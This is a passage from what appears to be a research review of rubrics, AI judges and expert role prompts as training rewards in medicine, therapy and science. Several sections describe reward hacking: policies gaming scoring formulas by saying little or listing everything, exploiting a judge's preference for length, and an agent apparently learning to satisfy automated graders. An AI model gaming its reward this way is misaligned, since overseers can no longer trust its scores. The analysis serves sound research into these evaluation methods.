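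Sometimes the models' criteria contradicted the experts'. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could attempt the rest, but a model's criterion required a breakdown of the next steps. A dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term "glycemic index", but a model's criterion required them to explain it. Training on the models' criteria would reward the policy for answers these experts had ruled out.

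This seems to conflict with the good results that Gunjal and colleagues got from model-written rubrics. The main difference is probably that their best rubrics came from a model that had read a vetted answer, whereas the models in Szymanski and colleagues' study saw only the prompt and, later, some possibly flawed outputs. The models in that study were also from 2024 and had minimal instructions. Szymanski and colleagues didn't test whether anyone's criteria made an AI judge more accurate, so their study shows that experts write more specific criteria but not how much this affects training.

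A compromise is to have a model draft the criteria and experts correct them. For the benchmark *Xpertbench* (2026), a model drafts criteria from an expert's reference answer, an expert rewrites them, and a second expert reviews the result. Most tasks have 15 to 40 criteria. The process is careful, but paying experts to repeat it for 20,000 training prompts would be hard to afford.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) warns that a rubric revised by a model can absorb the preferences of that model's family, so a policy from the same family earns reward for sharing them. The paper's experiments used only Claude models to write, revise and apply the rubrics, so the size of the effect may differ with other models. The paper also recommends testing a rubric on good answers as well as flawed ones, since a rubric that fails every answer looks perfect on a test set of only flawed answers.

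### One list for every explanation in a task

Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025), in *T-FIX*, wrote one list of criteria per task instead of one per prompt. Their seven tasks include predicting sepsis from hospital records, recognising emotions in online comments and classifying exploding stars. An AI research tool searched the literature and drafted criteria, and ten specialists in medicine, psychology and cosmology then removed, added and refined them. They left about 90% of the draft criteria unchanged. The drafts may have been good, but people also tend to accept a reasonable list they are given. For a similar reason, Szymanski and colleagues recommend asking experts for criteria before showing them any outputs.

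To score an explanation, an AI judge first splits it into separate claims, merging repetitions. The judge gives zero to any claim that is unsupported by the data or irrelevant to the prediction. It then groups the remaining claims by the criterion they relate to and labels each group a complete match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0). Each claim takes the score of its highest-scoring group, and the final score is the average over all claims.

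Suppose an explanation of a high sepsis risk makes four claims. The claims that the patient has a temperature of 102°F and a raised heart rate score 1 each, because both are in the record and fully match a criterion about signs of widespread inflammation. The claim that the patient is 37 scores 0 because the criterion on age concerns people over 65. The claim of "visible distress" scores 0 because the record doesn't mention it. The explanation's score is the average, (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5.

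Deleting the last two claims would raise the score to 1.0. The method divides by the number of claims, so it penalises padding and invention but not the omission of an important sign. *Rubrics as Rewards* divides by the total weight of the criteria, so it penalises omissions but not padding. A policy trained on either formula alone would have an obvious way to exploit it, by saying very little under the first or mentioning everything under the second. Havaldar and colleagues use their score to test models, not to train them, and using it as a reward would probably require combining the two formulas.

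When simply asked to explain their answers, six leading models scored between 0.87 and 0.92 on emotions but only between 0.36 and 0.56 on sepsis. Accuracy was not consistently related to the score across the tasks, which is another reason not to reward only correct answers.

The score estimates how plausible specialists would find an explanation, not whether it is faithful. The evidence that it does this well is encouraging but limited. Machine learning students trained by the experts checked the steps on 35 examples. The experts reviewed 10 to 20 examples per task and mostly agreed with the judge, though in medicine this took extra rounds of prompt changes.

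### Letting the judge read what the policy cannot

An AI judge may lack a fact it needs to apply a criterion. Bhattarai and colleagues addressed this by giving the judge the relevant passage from the source document. GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, used a collection of scientific and technical reports to write about 100,000 questions, each with a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model, scored its answers using the rubric and that passage. The 120B model ran only once per question, while the 20B judge scored 2,048 outputs at every training step.

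After training, the policy earned 71.7% of the available reward on new questions. It also improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks unrelated to the documents, which suggests that it had learnt more than how to score well with this judge. However, the comparisons are with the original model and a version given supervised training, so they don't isolate the effect of the hidden passage. The passage probably matters most when the judge is small or the subject is obscure.

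The policy lacks the text that the questions are about, as in the flawed experiment by Wen and colleagues, but here the judge has the text and can detect an invented figure. However, the weights in this method cannot be negative, so a wrong figure earns zero, the same as no figure, and guessing carries no penalty. To discourage guessing, the rubric needs a criterion that rewards avoiding unsupported claims. The same approach could work for the blood-test explanations if the judge had the clinical guideline or the patient's later results.

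### What experts know but do not write down

Much of an expert's skill is tacit, which makes it hard to write into a rubric. A doctor may see at once that a reply is wrong for a patient without being able to list the reasons. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) makes the same objection to rubrics for creative writing. A rubric fixes its dimensions in advance, and adding up scores for the parts cannot reproduce a judgement that the whole is right.

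Medical answers seem open to the same objection. Including every item on the list can make a reply worse, because a good doctor would have said less. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that about 90% of the weight in the rubrics it analysed rewarded the presence of some content, and less than 9% rewarded the absence of errors or other faults. When three judges rated the outputs without the rubric, the trained model beat the starting model on completeness but did worse on everything else, including overall quality.

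Experts can easily state much of their tacit knowledge once they have something to react to. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable before seeing any outputs. After reading three outputs per prompt, they wrote an average of 4.2 each. An expert who revises the list after reading a few outputs will add some of the criteria missing from the first version, and can do so again if the policy develops new faults.

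Written criteria will still miss some of the specialist's tacit knowledge, but the realistic alternative is usually an AI judge's overall impression, which also lacks that knowledge and is more easily swayed by length and formatting. Implicit aggregation also leaves room for an overall judgement, which may be why it did better than the weighted sum.

The reply is a persuasive argument for rubrics over unguided AI ratings. But the best evidence for it comes from HealthBench, which also scores answers against lists of criteria, so its scores don't reflect anything the lists leave out. A fairer test would have physicians compare answers from policies trained with and without rubrics. The physicians would be given no criteria and would not know which policy each answer came from.

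## AI judges told to act as dietitians and clinical psychologists

Writing rubrics takes specialists' time, whereas it costs almost nothing to add a sentence to an AI judge's prompt telling it that it is a specialist. Lee and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both did this, but their results don't show whether it helped. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested it directly by comparing a plain judge and a role-played one with registered dietitians and clinical psychologists. (Some of the same researchers ran the study in which dietitians and teachers wrote criteria.)

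The team compiled 25 questions in dietetics and 25 in mental health, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo each answered all of them. Ten dietitians, averaging 9.6 years' experience, compared the pairs of dietetics answers, and ten psychologists, averaging 15.2 years, compared the mental health pairs. For each pair, the experts chose the better answer overall, then answered two narrower questions, such as which answer was more accurate or easier to understand, and gave a brief reason each time. Each expert received a $75 gift card for 75 choices.

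The judge was GPT-4, which answered the same questions. The role-play version of its prompt added one sentence, such as "You are also a clinical psychologist." The rest was a general-purpose template for choosing the best output "from a human perspective", and it mentioned a leaderboard of "human-preferred answers". The judge was therefore instructed both to act as a psychologist and to predict what people in general would like. A prompt that described only the psychologist's standards might have had a larger effect.

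The table shows how often the judge agreed with the experts.

| Question | Dietetics: plain | Dietetics: role | Mental health: plain | Mental health: role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |

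On the overall question, dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and psychologists 72%. Telling the AI judge to act as an expert in the field raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points in each field, and Szymanski and colleagues conclude that the role generally brought the judge closer to the experts.

### How many answers the percentages stand for

With 25 questions per field, four percentage points is one question. The judge's overall agreement rose from 16 questions to 17 in dietetics and from 15 to 16 in mental health. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers combined the ten experts' answers, but every figure in the top row is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that they compared the judge with a single verdict per question, such as the majority's.

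Each field had 50 narrower questions in five categories, or about ten per category, so the fall in agreement on clarity from 70% to 40% probably means a drop from seven questions to four. If the role changed the judge's answer on only three of the ten, all three changes would go in the same direction by chance one time in four. The mental health percentages fit categories of nine to eleven questions, and the implied counts add up to 34 agreements out of 50 without the role and 33 with it. In dietetics, the total also stayed at about 30. So there is no sign that the role helped on the narrower questions overall.

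The same problem affects a follow-up with ten lay users per field. The plain judge agreed with them on 80% of the overall questions, and the role-played judge on 76%. A single changed verdict in each field, on a question where experts and lay users disagreed, could explain both the gain with experts and the loss with lay users. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that AI judges lean towards lay taste because developers train them largely on lay preferences. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p value of less than 0.0001 suggests. Agreeing with lay users on 20 of 25 questions and with dietitians on 16 gives a p value of about 0.2. The researchers presumably counted each person's answer as a separate observation, although everyone judged the same 25 pairs.

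### Chance, the experts' own agreement and the majority

An agreement rate of 64% is hard to interpret alone. A judge that tossed a coin would agree half the time, and nobody should expect 100% when experts disagree among themselves. One can instead calculate how far the judge gets from chance towards the experts' level:

rescaled agreement = (judge's agreement − 50%) / (experts' agreement with each other − 50%)

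| Judge | Agreement | Experts with each other | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietetics, plain | 64% | 75% | 56% |
| Dietetics, role | 68% | 75% | 72% |
| Mental health, plain | 60% | 72% | 45% |
| Mental health, role | 64% | 72% | 64% |

The role's effect looks larger here, but the gain is still one question in each field. The calculation also assumes that chance agreement is 50%. If the judge and the experts both favoured GPT-4o's answers 70% of the time, for example, they would agree on 58% of questions by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). The plain dietetics judge would then score 35% instead of 56%.

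The other assumption is that the experts' agreement with each other is the right benchmark for the judge. This holds if the researchers compared the judge with one expert at a time. If they compared it with the majority of experts, the benchmark is too low, because a majority is easier to match than a single expert.

To see why, suppose each expert picks the better answer 85% of the time and makes mistakes independently. Two experts agree when both are right (0.85², or 72%) or both are wrong (0.15², or 2%), so they agree about 75% of the time. The majority of ten such experts is almost always right, because their mistakes rarely coincide. A judge that always gave the majority's answer would therefore agree with each expert about 85% of the time, ten points more often than the experts agree with each other. So a judge can exceed the experts' rate of agreement with each other without knowing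 more than they do.

This advantage shrinks when experts disagree for lasting reasons, such as belonging to different schools of therapy. If experts were unanimous on half the questions and split almost evenly on the rest, two experts would agree about 75% of the time, and each would match the majority only about as often. Real experts presumably fall between these cases. If Szymanski and colleagues used the majority, the plain dietetics judge got between 40% and 56% of the way from chance to a typical dietitian, and the role-played judge got between 51% and 72%.

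### What the practitioners objected to

The written reasons show what some of the disagreements were about. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the reader what condition they probably had, based on a couple of nonspecific symptoms. A dietitian objected to a misleading statement about carbohydrates. The judge's reasons often repeated details from the answers without flagging such problems, though the judge usually shared the experts' preference for answers that advised seeing a professional.

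The judge also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer. The practitioners wanted detail where it was useful, but preferred short, well-organised answers in plain language. One psychologist praised a brief answer because a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder might worry about extra information.

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the role made this worse by drawing the judge towards technical language. That may be true, but the "clarity" category is a poor test of it. The category included both a question about which answer was more comprehensive and one about which was easier to understand, and a long answer could be more comprehensive but harder to understand. The judge's stated reasons are also weak evidence of why it chose as it did, because the researchers asked for them only after it had named its preferred answer.

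The AI judges' preference for detail would do more damage in training than one would expect from the agreement rates. Because the bias is consistent rather than random, it would teach the policy to write longer answers, the opposite of what the psychologists wanted. Agreement might also be lower during training, because the outputs would probably be closer in quality than answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo.

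GPT-4 dates from 2023 and much stronger judges are now available, so the agreement rates are of historical interest. But developers still write role prompts, and it matters whether assigning a role has the effect they hope for.

### What a role can change

A role changes which standards the judge applies, as *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) shows with a newer judge, GPT-5.4. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 to rate explanations of predictions by small machine learning models, such as lists of the features that mattered most. It rated them from the perspectives of a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user with no technical background. The table shows how much of the variation in each rating was associated with the role.

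| Quality rated | Share of variation associated with the role |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | 71% |
| Overall interpretability | 63% |
| Clarity | 60% |
| Help in deciding what to do | 47% |
| Help in trusting the model the right amount | 30% |
| Enough information for the task | 21% |
| Faithfulness | 7% |
| Transparency about the model's workings | 4% |

Judges in the end-user role generally gave the lowest ratings. This makes sense because an explanation's simplicity, unlike its faithfulness, depends on who is reading it. A role can therefore make a judge stricter as well as change what it looks for, though uniform strictness has no effect in GRPO.

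It is less clear that the ratings resemble those of real managers or developers. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues averaged the judge's ratings over all the roles, then compared them with average ratings from 48 people recruited online rather than from members of the four professions. The two sets of averages were strongly correlated (0.69, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking), but this doesn't validate the ratings from any single role.

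The role prompts named a profession but also gave the judge instructions. The manager's prompt, for example, asked for explanations that are easy to understand and show the main risks. Those instructions may explain some or all of the effect, and a developer could give them without naming a profession. A developer who knows that psychologists dislike unnecessary detail can tell the judge to penalise it.

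The judge was a poor test of faithfulness in every role. The researchers removed input features in the order of importance given by an explanation, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. Checking faithfulness requires this kind of intervention, but the results barely correlated with the judge's faithfulness ratings (−0.13). The ratings did track how stable an explanation was under small changes to the input, but a stable explanation can still be wrong.

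### What a role cannot add

A role prompt like "You are a dietitian" contains no facts about the specialist's field, such as the most added sugar a breakfast cereal should have. If the model learnt that limit during training, the role may make it more likely to apply it. The role can't supply a limit the model never learnt or correct one it learnt wrongly, but a rubric or clinical guideline can, because it puts the right limit in the prompt.

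The best evidence comes from tests with known answers, where added knowledge would improve accuracy. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023; later revised to include newer models) tested 162 roles on 2,410 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law, medicine and psychology. No role was significantly better than having no role, and some made the models less accurate. Roles that matched the subject did slightly better than other roles. But telling the model that it was talking to a lawyer, for example, worked slightly better than telling it that it was a lawyer, which suggests that the role doesn't supply a lawyer's knowledge.

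Picking the best role for each question in hindsight greatly improved accuracy, but with 162 attempts at a multiple-choice question, at least one is likely to be right by luck. Automatic methods of choosing a role in advance often did no better than choosing at random.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), a later study, found results more favourable to roles. It tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, a matching expert role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. The best combination was Llama-3.1-70B told to act as an expert in the question's subfield, which improved on 37% of tasks. The worst was Gemma-2-27B told to act as a very narrow specialist, which got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

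The same study found that details irrelevant to a mathematics problem, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", could reduce accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. That figure is a worst case, since the researchers took the most harmful detail for each task, but such details reduced every model's accuracy on some tasks. Measures to prevent this worked only for the largest models. A developer who gives a judge a vivid biography, with a name and a personal history, risks changing its verdicts for reasons unrelated to the profession. A small change in wording between two training runs would carry the same risk.

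Newer evidence points the same way. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 4*, found that expert roles didn't reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions, while telling a model to be a layperson or a toddler often reduced it. A role can therefore keep a model from using its knowledge, but cannot add to it. Basil and colleagues recommend focusing on task-specific instructions instead. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, one of them, Lennart Meincke, adds that roles matter less now than when language models first appeared.

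*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that detailed expert roles improved results in five of eight categories of open-ended task, including writing and extracting information from a text. They lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions in every subject area, though shorter roles lowered it less. An AI judge scores the open-ended test, so some of the improvement may come from answers sounding more expert.

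None of these accuracy tests required a model to judge somebody else's answer. A role may help more with judging, because a judge has to choose a standard as well as recall facts. But choosing the wrong standard was only part of the problem Szymanski and colleagues found. If a judge doesn't recognise that a premature diagnosis is dangerous, the prompt needs to include that fact, or the judge needs to be replaced with a better model.

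### Newer judges in specialist fields

Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, tested whether better models were enough. They took 200 texts from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine that experts had already labelled. They gave the models the experts' labelling guidelines and told them to act as experts in the field. The four standard models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched 64% to 69% of the experts' agreed labels on average. Results differed greatly even within law, where every model matched at least 83% of the labels on one dataset and none matched more than 47% on the other.

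Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average slightly. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did little better than the others. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the models misread the specialised guidelines, in which case more reasoning would only build on the misreading. The study didn't test the models without the assigned role. It also doesn't report how often a single expert would match the agreed labels, so it doesn't show how far the models fell short of a typical expert. The models are also at least a year and a half old.

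In law, *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) had open models judge whether passages from human rights cases were enough to explain the outcome. The models' agreement with a legal expert was at best fair (a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4). The plain dietetics judge's 64% agreement falls in the same range, with a kappa of 0.28 if chance agreement is 50%. However, the legal test covered only 30 documents, and the models often disagreed with one another about the same document.

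*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies and found that agreement depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Reported agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Structured documentation | 0.82 to 0.93 |
| Benchmark questions | 0.64 to 0.79 |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 0.47 to 0.90 |

These ranges combine different statistics, so a 0.7 may not mean the same thing in two studies. A low figure may also reflect disagreement among the doctors. In MedHELM, a large comparison, a panel of AI judges had an agreement score of 0.47 with clinicians, while the clinicians scored 0.43 with each other. The judge in HealthBench also agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves.

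Of the 49 studies behind these ranges, 13 used no human evaluators, and the median among the rest was three. Only one study tested whether its judge favoured longer answers, which was the most apparent weakness in the reasons GPT-4 gave.

### Judges that agree with experts more than experts agree

Several studies from 2026 report that an AI judge matched experts at least as closely as the experts matched each other. For *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computing or AI. Each person compared one of ten pairs of AI-written research reports, so each pair had five raters. The judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with 68% of the individual choices, while two experts who compared the same pair agreed with each other 58% of the time. The judge also matched the majority choice on eight of the ten pairs.

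This comparison is fairer than one with the majority alone, because the 68% measures agreement with individual people. With five people per pair and 58% agreement between them, a judge that always sided with the majority would have agreed with 72% to 78% of the choices. GPT-5.5 therefore came fairly close to the best possible result, on a task where the experts agreed with each other at a rate not far above chance. With only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the judge runs from 54% to 80%, so its lead over the experts is uncertain.

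*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) reports a much larger gap. Sixteen managers and an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated AI-written business decisions in ten scenarios on four criteria. The judge's scores correlated at 0.715 with the managers' average, while the average correlation between two managers was 0.158.

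Most of that gap comes from comparing the judge with an average and the managers with each other. If every pair of managers had the same correlation r, the correlation between one manager and the average of k others would be

r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.158 and k = 15, this gives an expected agreement of about 0.34 between a typical manager and the rest of the group. The judge's agreement with the whole group was 0.715, about twice as high rather than four and a half times.

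The managers' scores averaged 4.58 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good responses from bad ones and probably lowered their agreement. The judge was stricter, averaging 3.53. Ozturk Birim and colleagues didn't test whether the judge could rank several responses to the same scenario, as GRPO requires. They also didn't isolate the effect of a role, because they had the judge take the perspective of an experienced executive for one criterion, agreement with the decision, and didn't test that criterion without the role.

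Experts agree much more when the question is well defined. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts and a set of AI judges assessed submissions to a benchmark on scientific discovery. The judges' kappa with the experts' combined label was 0.82 on whether a submission was valid, while kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. The judges were also within the experts' range on the other two criteria. Their agreement with each expert was between 0.66 and 0.88, so the result doesn't depend on combining the experts' answers. This is stronger evidence for using an AI judge than the managers' study, because the experts agreed enough for their answers to serve as a standard of good judgement.

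The newer studies make it reasonable to expect a strong current judge to approximate an expert consensus on some specialist tasks, but they give little reason to attribute this to the role prompt. Artiles and colleagues mention no role when describing their judge, and it did as well relative to its experts as any of the role-played judges did relative to theirs.

### Agreement between AI judges

When experts are unavailable, it is risky to trust AI judges because they agree with each other. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared OLMo 2 32B, an open model, with human experts and 11 other models. In choosing between replies to the same hateful message, OLMo had an average kappa of 0.39 with the other models but only 0.11 with the experts. When the choice was about coherence, its kappa reached 0.76 with Llama 3.3 70B but was 0.21 with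 the experts. Stronger models are available, but OLMo's agreement with the other models tended to rise with their size, so larger judges may share more of their preferences.

Discussion between models has a similar limit. Tseng and colleagues had three models read one another's reasons and reconsider their labels. Accuracy improved and agreement became almost perfect, but the models had practically no way of reaching the right label if none of them had started with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its answer, even when another model had given a better one.

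Li and colleagues use the term "shared ignorance" for the case where a judge and the model it assesses lack the same knowledge, such as the fact that two medicines interact. A second judge from the same model family would probably miss the resulting error too, and telling either judge to act as a pharmacist won't reveal it. A real pharmacist would catch the error, as would a judge with a reference work on drug interactions in its prompt.

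Szymanski and colleagues recommend using AI judges to rule out the weakest models and experts to compare the rest. This works well for choosing among finished models, where a few hundred expert judgements may be enough, but during training experts can check only a sample of the outputs.

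## AI stand-ins for experts as the training reward in therapy, medicine and science

When an AI judge's scores are used as the reward, and not just to evaluate finished models, its mistakes can change how the model behaves, because the policy learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. Three projects from 2026 used AI judges this way in fields where expert judgement is expensive, and all three trained with GRPO.

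*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to hold short conversations in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to run an online medical consultation from the first question to the written treatment plan. Both models learned by talking to patients played by other language models. *COGTRL* (Kumbhar, Mashetty and colleagues, 2026) trained two models with about three billion parameters each to design research methods. Before each step of the method, the model writes a short passage of reasoning, which the researchers call a cognitive trace.

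A model can raise an AI judge's scores by learning the judge's biases, so higher scores from the judge used in training don't establish that the answers improved. If experts also prefer the trained model's answers in a blind comparison, the judge's scores probably reflected some of what experts value.

### What each judge had to go on

The judge in TherapyGym is similar to one that Zhu and colleagues proposed for explanations of human decisions, in which a stronger model acts as an expert psychologist. TherapyGym uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted to act as "an expert clinical psychologist". But the prompt also contains the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a rubric that supervisors of human therapists already use. The scale rates 11 skills from 0 to 6 and describes what earns each score. For agenda-setting, a therapist gets 0 for setting no agenda and 4 for agreeing with the patient on one that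 names specific problems. The judge also answers four yes-or-no questions about safety, such as whether the therapist failed to address a crisis.

Huang and colleagues tested several versions of this prompt against clinicians' ratings. Adding short examples of each skill raised the judge's average correlation with the clinicians from 0.51 to 0.56. Adding whole conversations with the clinicians' ratings attached lowered agreement, perhaps because the prompt became too long. Only the examples varied, so these comparisons don't show what the role contributed. Judging by the earlier tests of role prompts, the role probably contributed much less than the rating scale did.

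Liévin and colleagues gave their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the case file along with the conversation and the agent's notes. In one case, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips two weeks after starting lisinopril, a blood pressure medicine that can cause this. The simulated patient mentions only "a blood pressure pill" unless the agent asks which one. Because the case file includes the correct diagnosis, the judge can check whether the agent asked the question that reveals it.

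These facts describe a fictional patient. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the cases using an existing collection of diseases and their symptoms, then checked them for errors. An error in what the model learned about a disease could pass this check and enter the reward.

The judge in COGTRL had the least to go on. OpenAI's o3-mini received the research goal, the constraints, the policy's text and two lists of six criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. For the traces, the criteria were:

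- use of the goal and constraints
- scientific reasoning
- cause-and-effect logic that leads to the next step
- density of information
- accuracy
- attention to uncertainty and trade-offs

The judge, o3-mini, scored the steps on fit with the goal, plausibility, novelty, testability, feasibility and potential impact, with instructions to assess them "as if you are a real-world researcher". The problems came from published papers, so the researchers had the methods that scientists had used, but did not show them to the judge.

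### From scores to a reward

Huang and colleagues used nine of the 11 skills in the reward. They dropped the other two, guided discovery and the application of CBT techniques, because clinicians' own ratings of them agreed too weakly. This is a sensible filter, since a judge can hardly learn to track a standard that experts don't share. The published formula is

reward = sum of the nine skill scores, each divided by 6 − 0.1 × number of safety failures

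Taken literally, the printed formula lowers the reward less for ignoring a suicidal patient than for losing a single point on one skill, which lowers it by 0.17. However, a caption in the paper describes the reward as an average, in which case one safety failure would lower it as much as losing 5.4 skill points. The average seems more likely because, according to the paper, a penalty of 0.2 per failure often made the reward negative early in training. That would have been rare under the printed formula, since the untrained model's skill scores add up to about 1.4 and four failures subtract only 0.8.

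The policy failed 38% of safety checks before training, 43% after training without a safety penalty, and 13% after training with one. These figures come from the judge, but they suggest that rewarding therapeutic skill alone would not have made the model safer.

In ResidencyRL, the judge scores 26 items, mostly from 1 to 5, in separate calls for each topic. The researchers rescale the scores to between 0 and 1 and average them within six areas:

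reward = 3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 history-taking + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 style) − penalties

Suppose an agent scores 1.0 for diagnosis, 0.75 for management and 0.5 in each of the other areas. Its reward is 3 × (0.222 + 0.250 + 0.222) = 2.08. If it also invents part of the patient's history, it loses 2 points and is left with 0.08. An agent loses 3 points for recommending a harmful treatment, which is the full reward for a perfect consultation. The rubric for the bicarbonate question had no such penalty.

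Kumbhar and colleagues combine a score S for the method steps, a score T for the traces and a score F for correct formatting, with S and T rescaled to between 0 and 1:

reward = S + 0.5 × S × σ(T − 0.6) + 0.1 × F, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The middle term, uplift, is meant to encourage reasoning that improves the steps. But it only multiplies two scores, so a polished trace that accompanies a good step gets the same uplift score whether or not it influenced that step. The traces also have little effect on the total reward, because σ rises only from 0.35 for the worst trace to 0.60 for a perfect one. With a method score of 0.6, that difference adds 0.07 to the reward, about as much as raising the method score from 0.60 to 0.66.

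### How much of each reward rests on facts

ResidencyRL's reward has the firmest basis. Diagnosis, which makes up 22% of the positive reward, has a known answer, and many of the penalties are also checkable. A program counts excess turns and formatting errors, and the judge can check the transcript to see whether the patient reported a symptom. The history-taking score depends partly on whether the agent asked certain questions. For management, the case file establishes what the patient has, but choosing between a 4 and a 5 for a follow-up plan takes judgement, as does scoring empathy and natural conversation.

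TherapyGym has no answer key. Some of its items are nearly factual, such as whether the therapist set homework, while others, such as warmth, are impressions. The judge's correlation with clinicians was lowest, at 0.30, for setting an agenda, even though that looks like one of the easiest skills to verify.

In COGTRL, only the formatting can be checked, and it accounts for about 7% of the maximum reward. Whether a proposed coating would resist corrosion is a factual question, but answering it would take a laboratory, so the reward depends on whether o3-mini rates the proposal as plausible.

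### How well the judges matched experts

Two CBT practitioners on the research team rated, between them, the 116 conversations that Huang and colleagues used to test their judge. Across the nine skills in the reward, the average correlation between the judge's scores and the practitioners' ratings was 0.56. The average correlation between the two practitioners was about 0.61 on the 23 conversations that both rated. The judge was nearly as consistent with the practitioners as they were with each other, although 23 conversations give only a rough estimate of the practitioners' agreement.

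The judge was much less precise about safety. It flagged a mishandled risk of harm in 52 conversations, but the practitioners agreed in only 21, and it missed five cases that they had flagged. The researchers prefer false alarms to missed dangers, which is reasonable for screening. In training, a false alarm cancels out if it affects all four of the policy's conversations with the same patient. But if it depends on the therapist's phrasing, the policy learns to avoid that phrasing for no good reason.

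The same judge also scored 133 counselling sessions led by human clinicians, which the dataset's creators had labelled as high or low quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, the high-quality sessions averaged 0.41 and the low-quality ones 0.13, so the judge's scores carry at least some information about quality outside simulated conversations. But training requires the judge to rank four attempts by the same model with the same patient, which is harder than telling high-quality sessions from low-quality ones.

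After training, Liévin and colleagues compared clinicians' preferences with scores from a separate set of AI judges, which used criteria written for each case. In the 85 cases where clinicians preferred the trained agent, its score was typically 0.61 points higher than the untrained model's on a five-point scale. In the 12 cases where they did not, its score was still typically 0.31 points higher. The size of the lead therefore helped predict clinicians' preferences, but a lead alone did not. The researchers suggest that the agent had learned during training to satisfy automated graders of this kind.

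The AI judges used for COGTRL's final evaluation, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with human preferences in 77% of cases. This figure does not cover o3-mini, which supplied the reward.

### Gains measured by judges and by people

The table shows results from before and after training, or how often people preferred the trained model.

| System and measure | AI judges | People |
|---|---|---|
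| TherapyGym, skill (0 to 1) | 0.16 → 0.59 | 0.15 → 0.57 |
| TherapyGym, safety checks failed | 38% → 13% | 38% → 20% |
| ResidencyRL, management of the case | 3.98 → 4.52 out of 5 | Preferred in 75.3% of cases |
| ResidencyRL, overall | – | Preferred in 87.6% of cases |
| COGTRL, quality of AI research methods (Llama model) | 38.0 → 52.6 out of 100 | Preferred in 71.4% of comparisons, over both fields |

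In the TherapyGym rows, the judge is the one that gave the reward, and the people are the same two practitioners. They rated 20 conversations from each model without knowing which model produced them, and found almost exactly the same gain in skill as the judge. On the original scale, the average rose from 0.9 to 3.4 out of 6, where 3 counts as satisfactory. No part of this reward had a known answer, so the result shows that a stand-in for an expert can provide usable information even when it has only a good rubric and its own judgement.

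However, the practitioners co-wrote the paper and could probably often guess which model they were reading, because the trained one sets agendas and checks that the patient has understood. An outside clinician also rated ten conversations from each model and gave averages of 0.19 and 0.69. This supports the main result, but the standard deviation reported for the untrained model is strangely small at 0.012, which is less than one point out of the 54 available. Either the clinician gave all ten conversations nearly the same total, or the figure is actually a standard error.

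Safety improved less by the practitioners' ratings than by the judge's. After training, the practitioners found a mishandled crisis in 20% of conversations, compared with 10% for the judge. That is a difference of two conversations out of 20, but its direction is what would be expected if the policy had partly learned to avoid responses that the judge flags.

The evidence for ResidencyRL is the strongest of the three. Board-certified clinicians, who did not know which agent was which, compared consultations by the trained and untrained agents on 97 cases that other clinicians had helped design. They preferred the trained agent in 87.6% of cases (95% confidence interval about 80% to 93%) and the untrained one in 10.3%, with the rest tied. Liévin and colleagues treat their training judge's scores mainly as evidence that the agent learned to optimise its reward, and rely on outside tests to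 support the claim that it became a better clinician.

The clinicians' preference varied a lot by topic:

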